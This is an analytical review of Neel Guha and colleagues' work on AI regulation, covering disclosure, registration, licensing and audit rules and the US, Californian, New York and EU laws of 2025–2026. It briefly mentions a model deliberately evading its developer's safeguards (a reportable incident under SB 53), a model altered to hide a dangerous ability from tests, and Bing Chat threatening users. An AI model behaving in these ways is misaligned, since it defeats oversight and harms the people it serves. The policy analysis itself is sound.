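# Neel Guha on the feasibility of AI regulatory tools

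## Neel Guha's work and the questions to ask of a proposed AI rule

Neel Guha is a computer scientist and legal scholar who studies how governments can regulate artificial intelligence and how well AI systems do legal work. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Stanford University in 2018 and a master's in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. That year he became a fellow of the Stanford RegLab, a law school lab that studies regulation and governance, and he later entered a joint programme in law and computer science. He received his law degree in 2026, and Columbia Law School made him an associate professor on 1 July. Sources differ on the date of his doctorate. The CV he posted after the move lists it as expected in 2026, Columbia Law School's *Neel Guha* gives September, and Stanford Law School's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* already describes him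 as a graduate of both programmes. He has also written with Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, about liability for the use of AI in medicine.

In 2021 Guha contributed to two sections of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long Stanford report on models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Section 3.2, on legal applications, covered both the prospect of cheaper access to legal help and the difficulty of legal text, which is long, ambiguous and expensive to label. Section 5.4, on legality, covered open questions in American law about which data developers may train on, who is liable for a model's predictions, and what legal protection its outputs have.

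### The debate of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for AI safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the most advanced systems. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and joined Senator Elizabeth Warren in proposing a commission with licensing powers over the dominant technology platforms. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for an independent oversight body, licences and registration for advanced or high-risk models, audits, and public disclosure.

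In a November 2023 policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned that proposals to regulate AI could "distract, fail, or backfire". They published the full argument in the George Washington Law Review in December 2024 as *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, in which they examined four tools. Disclosure requires a company to tell the public about its system, and registration requires it to tell the government. Licensing forbids an activity until the government approves it. Auditing has someone check whether a system meets a rule, a standard or a claim.

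Eleven people wrote the article and share its views. Guha and Christie M. Lawrence, a lawyer, are the lead authors. The others include Deborah Raji and Percy Liang, both computer scientists; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and Daniel Ho, who directs the RegLab. The mix of backgrounds matters because they are partly criticizing people who know only law or only computer science. They write that computer scientists propose fixes that may be illegal, and that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.

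The title borrows the term "alignment" from AI research. Engineers worry that the objective they give a system will fail to reflect the human value behind it, or that the system's behaviour will not match the objective. The authors find the same gaps in legislation and call this the regulatory alignment problem.

### Six questions

Two questions carry the article. Would compliance stand a reasonable chance of materially reducing the harm, at a feasible cost? And can anyone comply at all? Taken apart, and arranged in the order in which someone reading a bill could use them, they become six:

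1. Which harm does the rule target?
2. Is that harm specific to AI?
3. Would compliance reduce it?
4. Do agreed technical methods exist for doing what the rule requires?
5. Does some agency have the staff, expertise and authority to run it?
6. Which values does the rule set against each other?

The first question is which harm the rule is meant to address. Guha and colleagues list ten kinds of harm that people have in mind when they call for AI regulation, from buggy code and biased bail decisions to lost jobs and global catastrophe, and the remedies can conflict. Someone who fears catastrophe may want to restrict access to the computing power that trains large models, while someone who fears that a few companies will own the technology may want the government to subsidise that computing power. Legislators who promise to address both concerns still have to choose between restricting access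 and subsidising it.

The second question helps identify rules that target the wrong thing. Training a large model, for example, uses a great deal of electricity. If the worry is carbon emissions, a general carbon tax would fit the harm better than a tax on AI computing, because it is hard to see why AI developers should pay and other heavy users of electricity should not.

One question to ask of a proposed rule is whether compliance would reduce the harm. It may not if there is what Guha and colleagues call vertical misalignment, a mismatch between the value a rule should serve, the objective it sets and the behaviour it produces. In hiring, for example, guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80 percent of the majority group's rate. If a screening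 program accepts 50 of every 100 men, it therefore needs to accept at least 40 of every 100 women. Developers commonly reach the ratio by discarding information that correlates with sex or race, which may include whatever best predicts how well a person will do the job. In that case, the program meets the ratio but judges everyone less accurately. Guha and colleagues add in the brief that the ratio may also start to resemble a quota, which antidiscrimination law disfavours, if an algorithm applies it strictly.

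Their other example is mathematical. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to whatever the database's owner publishes from it. The guarantee concerns two databases that differ in one person's record. For any set of possible results *S*, the probabilities must satisfy

P(result from the first database is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the second is in *S*) + δ

where the practitioner picks ε and δ. With δ near zero and ε at 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by about 11 percent at most. With ε at 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000, which protects almost nobody. Both settings count as differential privacy. A law that required the technique and left the numbers open would let a company comply and protect no one.

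The fourth question is whether a proposal is technically feasible. The method it requires may not exist. When the article appeared, for example, experts still disputed whether anyone could reliably watermark AI-written text. There may also be too many methods, as with fairness, which researchers have defined in ways that cannot all be satisfied at once. Or the method may work but undermine another goal of the law. The authors think a duty to explain every prediction has all three problems, since explanations of the most advanced systems are poor, specialists disagree about what a good explanation is, and providing explanations may make the system less accurate.

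The fifth question, institutional feasibility, is whether the government itself can carry out the rule. Guha and colleagues note that federal agencies struggled even with the duty to publish an inventory of their own uses of AI.

The last question, which remains even if everything else works, is about horizontal misalignment, a conflict between two values that a rule is meant to serve. To find out whether a benefits programme treats racial groups unequally, an agency has to know who belongs to which group. But under the Privacy Act of 1974, agencies should hold no more personal data than they need. When a 2021 executive order, since revoked, directed agencies to assess racial equity in their work, 21 of 25 agencies reported data problems that got in the way. Some of those problems may not have come from privacy law, so the count does not measure the conflict exactly, but it does show that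 a government can order its agencies to do something that its own data rules make very hard.

### The bioweapons example

The authors' longest worked example is the fear that chatbots will help people make biological weapons. They introduce it with an alarm from 2010, when the announcement of a cell with a synthetic genome led to a congressional hearing and predictions of amateur bioterrorism. A later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most do-it-yourself biologists were still learning the basics. The analogy is fairly weak, since one false alarm is little evidence that the next will be false, but it explains the authors' wariness.

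The 2023 version began with a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within an hour, students without scientific training got guidance from chatbots on how someone might cause a pandemic. The press covered the story, which contributed to proposals to halt, restrict, register or license large language models.

Those proposals do poorly on the six questions. The harm, a deliberate pandemic, is clear enough. It is only partly specific to AI, because making such weapons is already illegal and an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Guha and colleagues are most doubtful about the third question, marginal risk, meaning the danger that the model adds to what is already within reach. In an appendix, they compare the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia and find them substantially similar, so the marginal risk was unclear. Restricting large open models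 would also leave an attacker free to use smaller or proprietary ones. Technically, a regulator would struggle to say which models the rule covers, and institutionally it would need experts whom the government lacks. As for values, limits on open models would hinder outsiders who test such systems for bias and security flaws. Guha and colleagues would look first at the laboratories and suppliers, where existing controls have gaps.

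The appendix is weak evidence. It shows that an encyclopedia covers the same topics, but not that reading one helps a novice as much as an assistant that answers follow-up questions. Showing that takes an experiment, and Hong and colleagues have now run one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports their randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is far better evidence for the authors' doubt than their appendix, though a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it did not test people with training.

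The models have also advanced. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and they do not measure how much an attacker would gain. Still, a legislator in late 2026 can no longer assume that the models add little. The case for controlling laboratories and suppliers remains sound and is arguably stronger, because the physical steps matter more if more people can get good advice.

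### Why not one AI agency

Altman, Graham and Warren, and Blumenthal and Hawley all wanted a new regulatory body. Guha and colleagues advise against one that would act as a "superregulator", first because existing agencies already regulate AI. They count at least eight federal agencies that do so. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI, the Department of Transportation oversees self-driving cars, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed rules for brokers who rely on it. Housing, consumer credit, product safety, advertising and hiring each have an agency too. A new regulator would have to absorb these powers or negotiate over them, and it would know less about medicine or lending than the agencies it displaced. In their brief, they cite the Department of Homeland Security, which critics, including some of its former officials, accuse of hindering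 the coordination it was supposed to improve.

The second reason is that the government has too few AI experts. Fewer than one percent of new AI Ph.D.s went into government in 2022. At about the same time, the Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time staff, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to hire 25 technologists. If a new agency did recruit experts, it might take them from existing agencies. The authors suggest a shared office of AI experts within the executive branch, modelled on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. They admit that other agencies might ignore or resent such an office.

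The Ph.D. figure is old, and it counts one year's graduates, not the people already at work. Since then the Biden administration has run a drive to hire AI specialists and the Trump administration has cut the federal workforce, so 2022 is a poor guide to 2026. Better numbers are scarce in other countries too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records which bodies exist and what mandates they hold, but leaves for later research whether they have the specialist staff, budget or technical ability to carry out those mandates. Anyone assessing a bill has to check whether the text provides funding. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives a policy its top mark for resources only if it specifies dedicated or significant funding and requires technical, ethical and legal expertise in the oversight body.

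The staffing argument against a new agency is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of experts hurts eight agencies at least as much as one. Spreading a few specialists across the government may even waste them. The overlap argument is stronger, but it works best for AI in use, such as a bank's credit model, which has an obvious regulator. None of the eight agencies is the obvious regulator of a company training a general-purpose model that banks, clinics and schools will later use.

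### Reception and the charge of delay

The article's influence is hard to trace. Columbia Law School credits Guha's early writing on adverse event reporting, the collection of reports of harm or malfunction once a product is in use, with influencing current AI policy, but Columbia is his employer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, devotes a chapter to such reporting and holds that transparency often needs separate verification before it produces accountability. However, Cuéllar helped lead that project and Rishi Bommasani, who also co-wrote the article, was one of the report's main writers, so the similarity may come as much from the people they share as from the article's influence. The article's central analogy also appears in Tlaie's *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024),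 which examines the European Union's AI Act for the legal counterparts of known AI failures, such as gaming a proxy measure instead of reaching the goal.

The most serious objection is that asking for proof of feasibility first favours doing nothing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a version of it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, against a related paper by Bommasani, Liang, Ho and others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They point out that companies hold much of the evidence on AI risk and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never released a public report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. A legislature that waits for strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect certain risks. Industries that gain from waiting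 know this, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research.

Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by making them document tests or register models. Process rules produce evidence, so thin evidence is a reason to pass them, though it can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule.

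Much the same applies to feasibility. Agencies tend to acquire experts and methods once they have a job to do, and if Congress waits for the capacity to exist, nobody has much reason to build it. Koonin takes the feasibility argument further than Guha and his co-authors do. In a paper on the Hoover Institution's website, Koonin accepts that governments may be able to regulate uses of AI but argues that no single jurisdiction can constrain what capabilities exist. Waiting also has risks. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries that drop safety rules to win a technological race end up less secure, partly because any lead is so short: the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

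In their 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues wrote that the government's first job is to learn more about the risks and reliability of AI systems, and that it can start without much new capacity. They would begin with mandatory and voluntary adverse event reporting and with outside auditors under government oversight. They also accept light registration of models as a complement. All three have counterparts among the fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues recommend, so the two groups are close on the first steps. They disagree about how much harm a badly drawn registration rule could do. Casper and his co-authors think the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, while Guha and his co-authors expect evasion, and burdens that fall hardest on small developers. The charge that Guha and his co-authors would delay regulation fails on reporting, at least. It has more force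 against their treatment of heavier rules, because they never say how much feasibility would be enough.

Guha and colleagues also set aside whether Congress could pass a given law. They call this an important caveat, since lawmakers often accept a flawed scheme because it is the one they can get. The omission matters most for the second question. A carbon tax may suit the harm better than a tax on AI computing, and tighter control of laboratories may do more than a licence for chatbots, but a legislator with votes for only the worse option needs to know whether it is better than no rule. Guha and colleagues write that Congress, faced with disagreement over the details, may do nothing, as it has for a decade about privacy and online platforms.

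## Judging disclosure and registration rules

Disclosure and registration appeal to legislators because they leave most of the work to developers. An agency can order developers to hand over everything "relevant" about a system without knowing much about how such systems are built. Guha and colleagues accept that this makes both tools easy to introduce, but they doubt that either does much good unless someone asks for the right information, checks it and uses it.

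### Three levels of disclosure

A disclosure rule can apply to an institution, a system or a single prediction. At the institution level, an organisation lists its uses of AI. At the system level, a developer discloses details of one system, such as its training data or its scores on public tests. At the prediction level, a company tells people that AI produced a particular result, why it did so, or how certain the result is. Some prediction-level duties are older than the current debate, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement that a lender give its reasons for refusing a loan.

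How much a rule costs depends largely on whether it applies to each system or to each prediction. An agency may update a list of its systems once a year, but a large platform makes millions of predictions a day, and a rule that applied to each one could be prohibitively expensive.

Some disclosures would be unreliable however much developers spent on them. Federal guidelines for impact assessments call for developers to outline a project's "potential impacts or risks", but developers often cannot tell beforehand which harms are likely or how serious they would be. Company forecasts have the same problem, and securities law protects firms from liability for forward-looking statements that turn out wrong. Explanations of single predictions are also unreliable, and because specialists disagree about what makes an explanation good, two honest lenders could give different reasons for the same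 refusal. A bill is more likely to produce reliable information if it requires things a developer can measure, such as error rates for different groups of people.

In other cases the information exists, but the party required to disclose it doesn't have it. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they publish, and they averaged 15 percent for information about the effects of their models in use. A developer who lets anyone download a model may not know who uses it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore suggests getting usage information from the platforms that host models, which can count downloads and queries.

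### What makes a disclosure useful

Guha and colleagues use research on older disclosure laws to set three conditions: people must be able to understand a disclosure, act on it and verify it. Technical language and repetition both hinder understanding. People learn to ignore European cookie notices and California's cancer warnings because they see them everywhere. A legislature can require plain language or direct the disclosure at an expert who will interpret it, such as a doctor who reads a diagnostic program's error rates and explains the risk to a patient.

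People can act on a disclosure only if they have a choice to make. Fuel economy matters to a buyer comparing two minivans, but much less to one choosing between a minivan and a two-seat convertible. The main choices people make about AI are whether to buy a system and whether to follow its recommendation, and in both cases it helps to know how often the system is wrong. Guha and his co-authors therefore prefer disclosures about performance to disclosures about training data. They cite Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on carefully selected scientific writing, which still produced false science much as models trained on the open web do. Their preference makes sense for buyers and users, but less for a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books, or for an investigator looking for images of child abuse in a dataset.

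Food labels show why verification matters. People often propose "nutrition labels" for AI. Food labels are clear and easy to compare, but few shoppers can test what is in the packet, and the Food and Drug Administration gave up random sampling in the 1990s. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The government had little means of finding out whether the labels were accurate. Outsiders with access to an AI model can check some disclosures by repeating a published test, but claims about training data or a company's internal safety practices are much harder to verify.

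It is unclear how much enforcement a disclosure rule needs. One financial study in the article found that new accounting rules brought benefits mainly in places that tightened enforcement at the same time. Another, by Guha's co-author Colleen Honigsberg, found benefits for hedge funds without such enforcement. But hedge fund investors are unusually sophisticated, and the people who deal with a benefits agency or a landlord's screening program are more like the shoppers than like those investors.

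Disclosure can also do harm. In several studies, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable turning it down. Guha and colleagues also worry that technical details will help attackers and competitors, and that the paperwork will favour large firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which six of the article's eleven authors worked, however, treats these trade-offs as real but mostly avoidable for now, because AI companies already produce much of the information for their own use and publish so little of it. That seems right for summaries of test results and safety procedures, but less convincing for details of unpatched flaws, which the report itself proposes sharing first with those able to fix them.

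### The federal inventory

The US government's inventory of its own AI is a useful test of disclosure rules because agencies only had to describe what they were doing themselves. About thirty Stanford students spent over a year compiling a precursor. The information was spread across hundreds of agencies and officials, who had very different ideas of what AI was. A 2020 executive order then required agencies to compile and publish such lists. At most half of the agencies with known uses of AI did so, and small agencies struggled more than large ones.

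Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial recognition as AI. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, added the system to the public list after scholars pointed out the omission. They could check the list in this limited way because, by luck, the earlier Stanford study had described the system.

The figure of one half comes from the first years of the duty and counts agencies, not systems, so it is a poor guide to the lists of 2026. The problems behind it, defining AI and policing the exceptions, are more lasting. A loose definition covers ordinary software. When New York City considered rules for automated decisions, officials feared that the rules "would apply to every calculator and Excel document". In February 2024 the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, recommended narrowing two of the federal inventory's exceptions,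 as NIST's *NAIAC Document Archive* records. Anyone reading a disclosure bill should check how it defines AI, what it exempts and who will compare the published list with the systems in use.

### Deciding what has to register

Proposals for registration select AI systems by capability or by field of use. A rule based on field of use covers systems in sensitive areas such as policing or health care, whatever their size. This suits harms such as wrongful arrests or missed diagnoses. But the rule's scope is again hard to define, because hospitals have long used software to support clinical decisions, and it is unclear how much of that software counts as AI. Guha and colleagues add that a burdensome register could slow the use of AI in the public services that might gain most from it, which is another case of horizontal misalignment.

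A rule based on capability is meant to catch the most powerful models wherever people use them. But researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so legislators look for a substitute. One model bill would have counted a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions test. More often the substitute is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. Developers can estimate compute before they start, and fairly standard methods exist for counting it. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

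training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which puts it just over the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. With 16 trillion tokens it needs 9.6 × 10^24 and falls below. It is hard to believe that the missing text makes the model safe.

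The bigger problem is that compute tracks risk poorly. Better training methods can give a small model abilities that once required a large one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that compute doesn't reflect how many people use a model, and that a count of training operations misses the extra computation developers increasingly use to improve a model's answers after training. It recommends compute only as an easy first filter for models that may deserve a closer look. A legislature also has to decide whether to lower the threshold as small models improve, so that it keeps covering the same capabilities, or raise it as training runs grow, so that it covers only the leading models.

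A model's capabilities can also change after registration. Developers and customers can train a released model further, find better ways of prompting it, or connect it to other software. A regulator might decide that a model falls below the capability threshold and discover months later that a new tool has pushed it above. One response is to require a new filing after any material change, as many existing registers do, but AI models change this way often, and people outside the company that built the model make many of the changes.

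Finally, companies adapt to thresholds. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just under the limit, and the government later tightened the rule. Guha and colleagues point out that the rule has still worked if the slower chip is less dangerous. Test scores are easier to game. A developer could alter a model so that it fails a test for a dangerous ability but keeps the ability, and a harmless model might pass because the questions were in its training data.

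### How many filings, and how many honest ones

According to the article, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, hosted over 120,000 of them. A rule that covered one percent of those would bring in 1,200 filings. Hugging Face passed two million models in 2025, and one percent of that is 20,000. If an official could check one filing per working day, or about 250 a year, it would take five people to check 1,200 filings in a year and 80 to check 20,000. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to hire 25 technologists, less than a third of the 80 needed.

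The one percent figure is only an illustration, and few of these models resemble the ones that worry legislators. A high compute threshold would cover far fewer. The calculation is an argument against broad registers, especially ones that include later versions of models, but a weak one against a register of the largest developers.

Compliance is a problem for registers of any size. Sponsors of many clinical trials must post the results in a federal database, and a study found that almost 55 percent of sampled trials had broken the reporting rules. Late sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them. At the same rate, about 660 of the 1,200 AI filings would be late or missing, or 11,000 of the 20,000. AI developers may behave differently from drug companies and hospitals, but the study shows that a large fine achieves little if companies expect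 the agency not to collect it.

Registration can still improve behaviour. Honigsberg found that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Guha and colleagues also suggest that developers could register their tests before running them, as medical researchers do with trials, so that nobody can leave out an unflattering result unnoticed. But they warn that heavy filing requirements for open-source developers and academics would discourage the people who supply much of the public knowledge about large models. The government would then know less because of a rule meant to inform it, which is another example of vertical misalignment.

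### Adverse event reporting

Among disclosure and registration rules, Guha and colleagues most favor adverse event reporting. Makers of medical devices, for example, already have to tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The great advantage of such reporting for AI is that regulators don't have to predict every harm. They can wait for a pattern, then decide whether it calls for a new rule, a warning or the use of powers they already have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that reports can also help others price insurance or test whether a safety measure works.

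An adverse event reporting system needs a register because regulators have to know when two reports concern the same thing. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot and a clinic's note-taking program both get a dose wrong. The products have different names and sellers, so the reports look unrelated until someone sees that both products run on the same model. A register would also show which developer to call and whether the faulty version is still in use. The regulator has to link products to the models inside them, so a list of large models is not enough. Adverse event reporting therefore shares some of the problems with definitions and updates that make registration difficult.

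Several of Guha's co-authors have since proposed a design for reporting rules. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They fear that a broad duty to report would overwhelm the agency with poor reports and encourage companies to comply superficially.

The claim that reporting is cheap is somewhat doubtful. The article describes it as needing limited technical and institutional capacity, and Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) holds that it does not necessarily require massive new spending. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate in the billions of dollars for ten years of mandatory cyber-incident reporting at the federal cybersecurity agency. That programme covers far more companies than a register of leading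 AI developers would, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, investigating reports costs more than collecting them. The California report also notes low compliance with mandatory reporting in medicine, the same problem seen with clinical trials.

Companies may also stay silent for fear of lawsuits. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, raised this risk in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. A representative of the Future Society, an AI governance group, replied that taking part in a good reporting system gives a company evidence that it acted reasonably. Both can be true, because whether a report helps or hurts a company may depend on how careful the company was. Aviation deals with this problem by keeping some reports confidential and giving those who file them limited immunity.

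### The law in December 2026

California has gone furthest in combining these tools. Its SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions, and the larger ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains, but this ban does not help anyone detect them. The reports are also of limited use to a clinic that wants to know how often a model misreads a scan.

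Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that count: tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes injury or major damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Gailmard and her co-authors recommend mandatory reports for this narrow set of severe incidents. They also recommend a voluntary tier, which California lacks because the public may report only incidents of the same kind. Biased loan decisions and bad medical advice will mostly stay outside the system, although they are among the harms that incident reporting is best at revealing.

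The law also does little to ensure that reports identify the model involved. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the list has no separate entry for the model's name or version. A developer will presumably supply both, but a member of the public who knows only the name of an app may not know them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state's public records law does not cover the reports, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. In the article's terms, California has a disclosure rule for safety plans and something closer to registration for accidents.

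New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as the core of an earlier 269-page draft.

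The European Union's AI Act decides what to cover by both field of use and training compute. It provides for a database of systems in listed high-risk fields, such as law enforcement, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can also designate a model below that threshold based on its test results, its number of users or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to such models. This answers much of the objection to compute thresholds, and developers cannot rely on trimming their training data to avoid the rules. But developers have less certainty about whether their models will be covered, and the regulator has more work and needs experts to make these judgements.

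Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises doubts about how far that duty extends, which depends on one definition. The institute favours reading the definition in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger reasons to report voluntarily.

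### Did Guha's work influence these laws?

Columbia Law School cites no evidence for its statement that Guha's early writing influenced AI policy, but some exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the article twice in its chapter on such reporting, once for the claim that it is a critical first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation, and once for the choices involved in designing a reporting system. The report is, in turn, fairly closely linked to a statute. After it appeared in June 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 and presented the new version as an application of its recommendations.

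The evidence for Guha's personal influence is weaker. Guha did not work on the California report, although several co-authors did. The National AI Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) lists one of them, Daniel Ho, as a committee member. The committee recommended adverse event reporting in November 2023, the same month Guha and colleagues published their brief. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already included incident reporting in the framework they released two months earlier, so the idea did not start with the brief. The citations support the claim that the group's work helped shape California's approach, but they do not show that Guha's contribution was decisive or that the article influenced the laws in New York or Europe.

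## Judging licensing and audit rules

If the law requires only disclosures and forms, a developer can release a model once it has completed them. Under a licensing rule, the developer cannot legally release the model until an official approves it. The official needs a standard for judging the model, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a good one for general-purpose models. Under an audit rule, an auditor checks the model instead and needs a standard just as much.

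### Approving a model with no fixed use

Proposals differ on what should need a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have required one before deployment. Researchers at OpenAI suggested that development might need one too, because thieves could steal a model before its release and a company might never release a dangerous model widely. Warren and Graham's bill would have required licences only for platforms with enough users and sales. OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so that rule would probably not have covered it before then.

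Tests before approval work best when they resemble the way the product will be used. Car crash tests, for example, copy common accidents. But a hospital may use a foundation model to summarise notes while a bank uses the same model to answer complaints, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about the other. A regulator could license each use separately, but it would have to handle many applications and would overlap a lot with existing agencies. Or it could test the model for one danger, such as skill at hacking. Officials could measure that, but they would learn nothing about the model's other risks.

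Updates are a bigger problem for licensing than for registers because a licence decides whether anyone may use the model at all. Requiring a new licence for every update would slow repairs, but if no update needs one, the licence may soon apply to a model that no official has examined.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with both problems for years. It approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. Its public list passed 1,200 devices in mid-2025. These numbers show that an agency can license AI in volume when each product has a stated medical purpose, but they don't measure the quality of the reviews.

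The FDA has developed "predetermined change control plans" for updates. A company describes the changes it expects to make, and the agency approves the plan along with the device. For instance, the maker of a program that reads chest scans might get permission in advance to retrain it each year on new images, provided it still passes a set test. According to Guha and colleagues, the plans allow limited updates over time but not changes for a new setting or group of patients. This is a gap because a program trained in one hospital may do worse in another and need adjusting.

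It is hard to see how the developer of a general-purpose model would write such a plan, since its customers make many of the changes and find many of the uses. Slow reviews are another difficulty. In 2018 the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months. Anthropic's newest public model in June 2026 was Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Guha and his coauthors suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, so that both sides can learn before anyone writes licensing criteria.

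Guha has since written a paper of his own, "Designing Application-Specific AI Regulation". His CV lists it as work in progress, with 14 presentations between January 2025 and February 2026.

### What licences cost

Guha and colleagues expect licensing to do more than registration to favour large companies and hinder outside scrutiny. An industry also has a strong incentive to lobby the agency that licenses it. As an example of outside scrutiny, they cite a project that continuously scans open-source software for security flaws and has identified more than 30,000 issues, which it could not have done if only a few firms had access to the code.

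Guha and his co-authors take most of their evidence on the drawbacks of such rules from medicine and licensed occupations. One study of 63 new drugs and biological products put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in an occupation and lowers the pay of comparable workers who lack a licence. Other researchers linked lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. According to one historical account, licensing combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing.

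However, Guha and his co-authors also cite studies in which quality improved after states began to license previously unregulated health care occupations, such as midwifery. Further tightening seems to bring smaller gains. Together, these findings weaken the case against licensing somewhat. AI development has few binding standards, so it is closer to midwifery before licensing than to modern accountancy, and a modest first standard may do more good than the examples of mature licensing suggest. The drug figure is also a poor measure of what a licence costs, because it covers all research and development, some of which companies would do without a regulator.

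### Federal approvals in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government something close to a licensing system without a licensing law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

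Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing them. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. This is a clear case of vertical misalignment, since a rule about foreigners took the models away from Americans too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026).

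OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner describes both events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, and argues that the export controls made the "voluntary" programme voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

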